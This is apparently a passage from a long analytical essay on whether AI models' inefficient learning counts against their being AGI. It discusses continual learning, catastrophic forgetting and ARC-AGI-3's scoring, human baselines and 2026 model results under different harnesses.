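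L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large would reduce A/N^α to zero but leave B/D^β unchanged. With the published constants, A/N^α is about 0.8 times B/D^β if the developer chose N and D to make the best use of computation. Removing A/N^α would therefore let B/D^β grow to about 1.8 times its original size without raising the total error. Since β is about 0.28, the developer could use roughly one-ninth as much data. Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

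Patel takes this as a sign that people learn fundamentally more efficiently. He may well be right, but a system that learns less efficiently could still reach the breadth of human intelligence. Anyone who thinks that is possible should expect such an AGI to have used far more data than a person, so hearing that a particular system did shouldn't much lower their estimate that it is AGI. Someone who thinks it is impossible will set *p* near zero and treat the same gap as close to disproof. Bayes' rule can't settle that disagreement, because the observer has to choose *p* before applying the rule.

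Gaps that testers find only after a long search, like ARC Prize's, are also weaker evidence that a system is not AGI. If such a search would find a gap in 85% of AGIs and 99% of other systems, finding one should lower the observer's estimate that the system is AGI only from 30% to 27%.

A second gap may also be weaker evidence than it seems. With *p* at 60%, one gap lowers the estimate to 22%, and an independent second gap lowers it to 16%. But if the system did badly at both games because it couldn't make out small objects on the screen, the second result adds almost no evidence.

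Very large gaps can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that only 2% of AGIs would need over 100 times as many moves as people to learn an ordinary new game, compared with 60% of other systems. A gap that large would lower the observer's estimate that the system is AGI from 30% to 1.4%. For most purposes, that is low enough to conclude that the system is not AGI, unless it couldn't see the screen properly.

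## From 2025: the argument from slow learning on the job

Some people base the argument from slow learning on jobs rather than on puzzles or video games. A new employee may be little use in her first month and very good by her sixth, because she notices some of her mistakes and colleagues tell her about others. An AI model put to work on the same day is mostly no better six months later, unless its developer releases a new version. *Continual learning* means keeping and building on what is learned during use, over weeks or months. In 2025, AI models' lack of it became a popular reason for doubting that AGI was near.

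Patel (2025) made the case in June from his experience running a podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but was more bothered that they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, whereas all he could do for a model was rewrite its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after her first mistake and giving the next beginner written notes, which would not teach anyone to play, however good they were.

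Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He also suggested defining AGI as a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

That definition doesn't mention learning, so Patel needs evidence that slow learners can't do the jobs. He describes a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training programme for every such task in every workplace.

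This is a plausible account of many jobs, but Patel's evidence that learning is what holds models back comes largely from his own podcast work. In a reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that some simple extra training would solve the podcast problems. He also pointed out that models at the time fell short of programmers who had only three hours for a task, which is too little time for learning on the job to explain much of the gap.

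A direct test would give a person and a model the same job and the same feedback for six months, and score both throughout. Suppose a new bookkeeper gets 30% of entries wrong in the first week and 5% by the sixth month, while a model gets 8% wrong all along. The model would do better than the bookkeeper in a one-week test but worse in a test in the sixth month. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark listed in Gwern's *‘continual learning’ directory*, measures how coding agents get worse over long tasks with repeated changes. To measure a learning gap, researchers would also need to know how people's work changes over the same tasks.

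### Why a model doesn't keep what it learns

A language model's parameters hold what it learned in training, and they normally stay fixed once people start using it. Its *context*, or current input, holds what has come up in the current session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the lack of a path between context and parameters to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new long-term memories. Patel found that a model's suggestions for an essay became good after he rewrote the essay's first few paragraphs, but the next session began with the bad suggestions again.

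Developers could try to make the context long enough to hold six months of work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes per token of context. If an employee hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about 2.8 million tokens, which would take up roughly 900 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's parameters. Watching a screen would add about a million tokens an hour.

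Newer designs can store a context more compactly, and not everything an employee reads is worth keeping. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks learning in context may be enough. Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei expects this learning to fall between people's short-term and long-term learning, and says the lack of human-style learning probably doesn't matter. But Amodei also told Patel that a model may do worse if its context is much longer than those it was trained on.

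Written notes take up less space. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in 2026 as text files that the software around a model inserts into its context when they seem relevant. Sometimes they aren't relevant, and the model might, for example, end an answer about fruit flies by mentioning the user's job search. Notes can also leave out something important. Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid improvements they had worked out together because its summary didn't include the reason for them.

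Notes probably work better for facts than for skills. A new editor can learn from a page of notes that the boss hates slow introductions, but the notes are much less useful for recognizing one. The saxophone example may exaggerate the problem, though, because the next student has never played an instrument, while a language model has already learned a lot about editing and may need only this boss's preferences.

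Developers could instead update the parameters during use, but this can erase earlier skills, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose a simple model estimates a courier's fee by multiplying a parcel's weight by a single parameter, which training has set to 2. A new client pays 3 per kilogram. If the developer trains the model only on the new client's parcels, the parameter moves to 3 and the estimates for the old clients become wrong. A second parameter for the new client would solve the problem in this example. Large models have billions of parameters, but each one may contribute to many skills, so a change that helps with one task can damage others. To reduce this damage, developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this takes more computation.

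Updating parameters also tends to take a lot of data. Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, a product that already learns in use. It predicts the edits a programmer will accept and learns from over 400 million requests a day, all for the same kind of prediction. A single employee's week of work provides far less data.

A method called *on-policy self-distillation* might help. After a long session, the developer trains the original model to make the predictions that it would have made with the whole session in its context. Ideally the model then acts as if it remembered what mattered, without having to memorize a transcript. Nobody has to score the work, but the method can only preserve what the model learned during the session.

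Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and error from rewards), is more optimistic about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 interview, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that they can learn something new. Sutton and his colleagues developed it mainly for a related problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn.

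### Driving lessons

A system could remember everything it learned and still need far more practice than a person. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, while another does very well after 100. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career.

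Sutskever also mentioned Yann LeCun's example that teenagers can learn to drive in about 10 hours. Dwarkesh Patel puts it at about 20 hours. He says that even if a teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

Driving may not be a good example, because evolution could have given people much of the ability it requires. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving, although he had spent most of his life at his parents' house. He thinks mathematics and programming are stronger evidence that people have a better way of learning, since our distant ancestors did neither. That makes evolution a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people may learn mathematics using abilities, such as language and a sense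 of space, that evolved for other purposes.

Part of Sutskever's explanation is that people can tell how they are doing before they finish. A teenager who drifts towards the kerb knows at once that she is driving badly. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and then has to learn from that one score which steps were good. A *value function*, which estimates how well things are going along the way, would let it learn sooner. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient but thinks models' poor generalization is a deeper problem.

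He also thinks the usual standard for AGI is wrong. If an AGI must be able to do every job, a human isn't one, because each of us lacks most of the necessary knowledge and relies on continual learning. He would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This is close to Chollet's view. Current models are nearly the opposite, since they start with a great deal of knowledge and add little to it on the job.

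### Learning from much more experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning group at Google DeepMind, and Sutton also want AI systems to keep learning throughout their lives. They say that language models have mostly worked in short episodes and carried little or nothing from one to the next, while people and other animals have a single stream of experience that lasts for years. A system that teaches Spanish could follow a student's progress for months and use her exam results to improve its teaching. If it learned only from experts' opinions of its lessons, it couldn't discover a method that the experts underrated.

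Silver and Sutton argue that systems should learn continually, which gives little support to requiring that they learn as efficiently as humans. They expect the data that systems generate through experience to far exceed the human data used today. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated another hundred million, far more than any human contestant has practised on. A system could therefore learn continually from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton want, and still fail the learning-gap criterion.

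Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April, according to Fortune (2026). Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say it aims to build a "superlearner" that learns everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, has similar aims. He says people who speak of "continual learning" are just describing learning.

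Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. Others hope that simulated practice can make up for a shortage of real experience. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to practise. But for every step EfficientZero takes in the real game, it plays out dozens of simulated games. It learns faster than the novice if we count only real play, but probably more slowly if we also count the simulated games.

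For most purposes it seems fair to count only real play, since simulated mistakes hurt nobody and people also rehearse things in their heads. But the simulation has to be accurate. A program can learn the rules of an Atari game well enough to practise alone. Simulating an election campaign would be much harder, and if the simulated voters didn't behave like real ones, more practice might make the program worse at campaigning.

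### A thousand copies

A company can also give a model more experience by running many copies of it and, if the company solves the problem of updating the parameters, combining what they learn. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours, or about six months, to learn a job, and a model needs 50 times as much experience. One copy would need 50,000 hours, which is 25 years of full-time work. But 1,000 copies that pooled everything they learned would need only 50 hours each, a little over a working week.

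The copies still need 50 times as much experience as a person, because they use 50,000 hours between them and the person uses 1,000. An employer would mainly notice that the model learned the job 20 times as fast. But if a novice makes a costly mistake every ten hours, the person would make 100 mistakes while learning and the copies would make 5,000.

The calculation assumes that each copy's experience is equally useful and never repeats what another copy has learned. Patel expects diminishing returns. He says the first 1,000 copies working as consultants might each learn a lot, and the next 1,000 less. If only one hour in 20 taught the group anything new, each copy would need 1,000 hours, and the advantage over the person would disappear.

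It also assumes that the job is the same everywhere. Suppose 80% of what there is to learn is common to every firm, 20% is particular to each one, and each hour of work teaches only one or the other. The copies can share the common part, which takes them 40 hours each. But each copy has to learn its own firm's ways alone. A person needs 200 hours for that, and a copy needs 50 times as long, which is 10,000 hours, or five years. The pooled copies would learn the whole job faster than a person only if no more than about 2% of it were particular to each firm.

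This supports Patel's point about the biologist's slides, but the result depends on each copy learning the local part as inefficiently as the rest. If a copy could learn the firm's ways from its context or from notes, with no more experience than a person needs, that part would take 200 hours and the whole job would take 240. Pooling helps most with common skills, and context helps most with local ones, so a system that used both could do well even though its training was very inefficient.

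Some lessons also take a fixed amount of time. A thousand copies managing vineyards could see 1,000 harvests in a year, but they would still have to wait until autumn for the first. If what they should try next year depends on this year's harvest, adding copies doesn't remove the wait for the second.

Finally, someone has to combine what the separate copies of a model learn. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says that merging many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one for a single user. Malicious users might also teach one copy something harmful that then spreads to the rest. Keeping the versions separate can be expensive, because computers run a model efficiently only when they handle thousands of requests with the same parameters at once. Patel estimates that running a personal version for one person might take over 100 times as much computation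 for the same work.

### Slow learners that do research

Even if models can't learn most jobs efficiently, they might have very large effects by doing a few jobs well. Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job from little experience. AI could make up for slow learning with more data, more computation and artificial practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly weighs automated researchers' poorer sample efficiency against their faster thinking and the number of copies that can run at once.

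In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI, after people had failed for most of a century. By November 2026 he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

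Patel still sees a learning gap in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He also lists how fast people master new video games as one of their main advantages over AI. He changed his forecast because models had progressed so quickly in mathematics, where they can try many ideas and check the results. He thinks much of AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better at predicting text it hasn't seen.

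His two views are consistent, because slow learning can be a good reason to think that GPT-6 isn't AGI without being much evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

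## July 2025 to March 2026: a test that counts the actions needed to learn

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to compare how many moves people and models make before winning a small video game they have never seen. Comparing them over six months in the same job would be slower and more expensive.

ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 with three public games and kept another three hidden. A month later, over 1,200 people had played more than 3,900 games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). ARC Prize didn't use their results as a human standard, because some people might have practised anonymously before logging in.

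ARC Prize also held a contest for programs. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned what it could click. Two lower-scoring entries show how much the scoring rewarded using few actions. One completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. The other, which used a language model and often crashed, completed a single level in 79 actions and scored 3.70%. Even so, ARC Prize concluded that random search had worked too well in some of the preview games.

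### The games

For the full test, ARC Prize hired eleven game developers, tried out 414 candidate games on people and ended up with 135. It released the test on 25 March 2026 in three parts:

- Anyone can play the 25 public games.
- ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak.
- It keeps another 55 fully private for its contest. Entrants hand over their code, and ARC Prize runs it on its own servers.

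The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones and are harder for both people and machines. ARC Prize leaves public-game results off its official leaderboard. To show why, it published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A player who gets stuck can restart the current level but can't return to an earlier one, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action. Each game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in total across the public games. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the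 player has learned so far.

The developers could use only Core Knowledge, and had to make each game different from the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a rough check for similarity that compares programs that play the games. If one program could play two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too alike. ARC Prize also wanted random button-pressing to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but was more lenient about first levels. Random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

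### Learning ls20

In ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to an object that displays a matching one. Nobody tells the player this. A first attempt might go like this.

She presses each key once and finds that four of them move a block around the map. A symbol in the corner of the screen resembles one on what looks like a door, so she moves the block to the door, but nothing happens. On the way back she crosses a mark on the floor and notices that the symbol in the corner has turned sideways. She guesses that the two symbols have to match, so she crosses the mark until they do. When she returns to the door, the level ends.

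Suppose this takes her 34 actions, and someone who knew the rules would need 13. ARC Prize would say she spent some actions on *exploration*, to find out how the game works, and the rest on *execution*, to carry out a plan. The score counts both. On the second level she should need less exploration, unless the level introduces something new, such as a mark that changes the symbol's colour.

A record of her moves wouldn't show when she realised that the symbols had to match. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3 games, and lined up their guesses and plans with their actions. ARC Prize's score uses only the actions. A player who works out the rule and one who finds the solution by luck get the same score if they take the same number of moves, though a player is unlikely to stay lucky for six levels.

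### From moves to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. To calculate it, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Count the actions the AI took on each level it completed. Any level it didn't complete scores zero.
2. Divide the human *baseline* for that level, a number of actions taken from human tests, by the AI's number.
3. Square the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.
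4. Apply a cap, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play elsewhere.
5. Average the levels of each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
6. Average the games.

In a hypothetical game with three levels, an AI matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weight | Weight × squared ratio |
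| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.5 and the weights to 6, so the AI scores 25%. Without squaring, the score would be 2/6, or 33%. If the score were the share of levels completed, it would be 67%. An AI that finishes only the first two levels can't get more than 50% under RHAE, however well it plays them.

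ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for an AI that takes twice as many actions as people. It gives later levels more weight because they are harder and depend on what the player should have learned earlier.

ARC Prize also stops an AI that has used five times as many actions as people on a level, because running a leading model on a full set of games could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Chollet has said that this limit makes almost no difference to the score. That is true for the level where the AI is stopped, since an AI that needed more than five times the baseline would get less than 4% for it. But the AI also never reaches the later levels. In the invented game, an AI that needed 60 actions on level 1 and then matched the baseline on levels 2 and 3 would score 84% without the limit and zero with it. AIs that start this slowly and then catch up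 may be rare, but the test can't detect them with the limit in place.

### Two baselines and two caps

Published accounts of the scoring differ because ARC Prize changed it about three weeks after the launch. The March 2026 version of the technical report sets the baseline at the second-best of ten first-time players on each level and caps a level's score at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. Since then, the baseline has been the median player on each level, and the cap has been 115%.

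ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline at the "upper median" number of actions among the people who completed the level. If four or five people did, that is the third-lowest number. The formula in *VISTA* (2026) applies the cap after squaring, so an AI reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A whole game still can't score more than 100%.

ARC Prize made the change for two reasons. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to reach, so the second-best player might have done well partly by luck. The old cap also let one poor level spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. In the invented game, a player who used half the baseline number of actions on levels 1 and 3 but took 30 actions on level 2 would score 81% under the old cap and 91% under the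 new one.

The new baseline is more lenient on levels that many people finish, but not on levels that only two or three finish, because the upper median player is still the second-best. In 5 of the 25 public games, only two or three testers finished the last level, which has the most weight.

ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. It also republished fifteen games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the versions and found that the human baselines had changed for most of these games, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

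### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC Prize introduced the test in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it wrote, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two percentages measure different things.

The human figure comes from tests that ARC Prize ran in person in San Francisco. ARC Prize recruited members of the public of various ages, occupations and levels of education, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and didn't tell them the tests were related to AI. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game. Staff suggested moving on after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30.

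ARC Prize gives the number of participants as 458, while the technical report gives 486 people and 2,893 attempts across all the candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Successful attempts took 8.1 minutes, compared with 5.9 for unsuccessful ones.

ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two people completed all its levels. "Humans score 100%" means that every game met this requirement. People got through about nine games in a session, so the 100% combines different people's successes on different games and isn't any one person's score. ARC Prize had used much the same convention for the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 of that test's semi-private puzzles.

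The records for the public games give a better idea of how individuals did. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. At least ten of those 14 completed six or more of its nine levels.

Finishing a game is a demanding standard, but requiring only two of ten testers to meet it is a lenient way to decide that a game is easy. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers did. ARC Prize also left out sessions in which people raced through games without much effort, and counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. Both rules probably raise the human completion rate.

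However, most people who failed stopped long before the time limit. They earned the same $5 for an easy game as for a hard one, so giving up on a hard one could be sensible. More of them might have finished with more time or a larger reward, so the proportion who could finish is probably higher than 42%.

### The launch scores

ARC Prize tested four leading models on the semi-private games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.00%.

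A score this low could mean, for example, that a model got nowhere in most games or that it made a slow start in all of them. Suppose every game had six levels. A model would score 0.26% if it matched people on the first level of three games out of 55 and completed nothing else. It would get the same score if it completed only the first level of all 55 games, taking about 4.3 times as many actions as people each time.

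Kamradt told Push to Talk that early models tended to mistake the game for a familiar one, such as Battleships or Pac-Man, and then couldn't abandon that idea. The interviewer mentioned a Google researcher who had seen Gemini mistake a game for Activision Tennis. If this was common, the models' extensive knowledge was hurting their performance to some extent. People also bring expectations to a new game, like the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment who went straight to the princess, but they seem to drop them sooner when the game doesn't respond as expected.

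In the public game vc33, the player has to adjust the volumes of objects until they reach marked heights. Six of ten testers completed all seven levels. According to Push to Talk, no general commercial model had completed even one. This comparison doesn't depend on RHAE, and it would have been enough on its own for the disproof claim.

### Whether the scoring created the gap

Critics of the launch scores objected that ARC Prize had chosen a strong human baseline and then squared every shortfall from it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were not on the same scale. momom2, a LessWrong user writing about the revised rules, called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The user complained that ARC Prize had defined people as scoring 100% without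 working out what an average person would score, and had made the score informative only for systems close to human level.

The baseline was demanding. Someone who completed every level with 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would have scored only 44%. The second-best player could also differ from level to level, so even a very good player would probably fall short of the baseline on at least one.

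Chollet, posting as fchollet, answered critics on Hacker News. He wrote that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed: "It's not like we tested Stanford grad students." He pointed out that other AI tests use people with doctorates as their human standard. He said that even the best first-time player took many more actions than the game required, so the second-best player's count was well within reach. He defended the formula as a standard one based on Success weighted by Path Length, a robotics measure that gives a robot credit for reaching its destination, but less credit if it took a roundabout route.

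The robotics measure supports counting actions but doesn't explain the squaring. ARC Prize's description of its scoring in August 2025 mentioned neither squaring nor level weights. But these choices can't account for much of the gap. If an AI has to stop at five times the baseline number of actions, its ratio on any level it completes is at least 0.2, so squaring divides its credit for that level by at most five. Giving full credit for each completed level, regardless of the number of actions, could multiply the score by at most 25.

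| Model | Score at launch | Highest possible score without squaring | Highest possible score if the number of actions didn't matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | About 0% | About 0% |

The last column still gives later levels more weight. By the same measure, people scored about 67% on the five public games that exactly ten people tried. Those games are easier than the semi-private ones, which favours people, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap between 67% and 9%. The choice of baseline doesn't matter to these two figures, because they use it only to set the limit.

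So momom2 is right that the scale works poorly for systems far below human level. In March 2026, it compressed any differences between Gemini and Grok into less than half a percentage point. But any reasonable scale would have put all four models far behind people.

### What people and models were told

ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information. Both were told which actions were available, but not that this was an ARC test. The models were told that they were playing a game and that the goal was to win. They were also told that their replies would carry over to the next turn, which people didn't need to know.

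But people saw each screen as a coloured picture, while the models received it as text, with 4,096 cells to read. This may have handicapped the models, as it did with the grid puzzles. Memory also differed, and OpenAI later found that changing how much its model could remember made a large difference.

ARC Prize argues in its technical report that neither the format nor the models' perception was limiting their performance. It cites an experiment in which a harness from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to search and rearrange the record of its moves. On a version of the game tr87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

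The tr87 result shows that the text contained enough information to play that game well. The format may still have made the game harder, because code for rearranging the record may have helped the model with that problem. The bp35 result is better evidence for ARC Prize's position, since the same help made no difference there. ARC Prize's main conclusion from the two results was that a harness built around a few known games doesn't reliably help with others.

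Chollet, like Kamradt, replied that an AGI shouldn't need special help with a new task if ordinary people don't. According to The Decoder, he thought that either AGI is possible, in which case an AGI will solve these games, or AI will always need people to adapt it to each new task. But someone could believe AGI is possible and still think a low score under these conditions partly reflects how a model sees and remembers the game. Giving a model a picture instead of a list of numbers wouldn't tell it anything about how to win.

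The Decoder also pointed out that reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. People had at most 30 minutes for a whole game, including thinking time. This difference favours the machines, so it can't explain why they scored so badly at launch.

### The average tester

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester scored 48%, based on the records of human play that ARC Prize had released. This was the figure that momom2 had complained was missing. From graphs, and with help from an AI model, momom2 had guessed it was between 40% and 80%.

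OpenAI makes some of the models that ARC Prize tests, so it had an interest in a low human score. Still, 48% is consistent with the completion rates. If the people who finished a game averaged 75% on it and everyone else averaged 28%, the overall average would be 48%.

The "average tester" is an average of the records for each game, not one person who played them all. *Tycho* (2026), which also compares AI systems with the human records, explains that the public files don't identify the same person across games. The number of usable records varies from 10 to 54 per game, so the average depends somewhat on whether each game or each attempt counts equally.

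OpenAI's estimate covers only the public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier, so people would probably average less on the hidden ones. OpenAI also made the estimate after ARC Prize had relaxed the baseline and the cap. The same play would have scored somewhat lower under the launch rules.

In March 2026 the learning gap was so large that it hardly mattered whether the human standard was an average tester (48%) or a strong one (100%). With the 48% standard, GPT-5.4's launch score of 0.26% would be about 1/185 of the human score instead of 1/385, though the 48% and the 0.26% come from different sets of games.

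The choice of human baseline matters much more once machines score in the middle of the scale. A model that scored 60% on the public games would beat the average tester, but anyone who compared it with the advertised human score of 100% would conclude that people still learned the games far more efficiently.

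## April to December 2026: the measured gap closes

Leading models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to almost 100% in a little over five months. At the beginning of May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's latest model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. These are official scores on the semi-private games.

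Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found Sol's 7.8% both terrible and remarkable. It was terrible for a model that could work on famous open problems in mathematics, but it was about 18 times its predecessor's score. Alberto noted that anyone who extended the trend line would expect models to saturate the test by the end of the year. It took eight weeks. (Alberto also wrote that people reliably score over 90%, which is nearly double OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.)

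### Forgetting between moves

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Finishing Pokémon is weak evidence of fast learning, since the internet has many guides to the game. But Sol had also beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

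OpenAI examined Sol's attempts at ARC Prize's games and traced much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the guesses and plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens, and a level can easily take more moves than that.

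Forgetting like this can add to a player's moves as well as her time. Suppose a level has ten buttons, one of which opens the exit. A player who remembers which buttons she has tried will need 5.5 presses on average. If she forgets after every press and picks at random again, she will need an average of 10. With a human baseline of 5.5, 10 presses would score (5.5/10)², or about 30%. Someone who saw only the number of presses would think she learns slowly, when in fact she forgets what she learns after each move. Sol's forgetting was less severe, since it could see its recent moves.

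OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, *compaction*, summarizes old context instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so a better learner can't explain the extra 25 points.

People also remember their plans from one move to the next, which makes the second run a fairer comparison with the human testers. Comparing one company's model with another's is harder. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that every model faces the same conditions. The dispute was about whether the conditions were the same, since ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that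 lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

But OpenAI's result doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, because Sol scored its 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the harder semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games.

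Chollet accepted OpenAI's two settings. He rules out any harness that was built specifically to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge about its format. He allows general-purpose settings if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

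How much depends on this rule is clear from a third harness, Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, presented the same month. It has a model write down how a game works as a computer program, check the program against the moves so far, and plan its next moves inside it. With Schema, Sol scored 95.4% on the public games. So the same model on the same games scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 95.4%, depending on the software around it. (Schema's figure is a little flattering, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.)

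Chollet's rule would allow the 38.3% and probably exclude the 95.4%. That fits his 2019 formula, which counts a developer's ideas about how to solve a task as priors. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because writing down a theory and testing it is a good way to learn almost anything. A student who had learned that method at school could use it, but she would have to think of using it, whereas Schema prescribes it.

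### Practice on the format

Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, having seen the model translate games into algebraic notation and work out equations for reflections without being told to.

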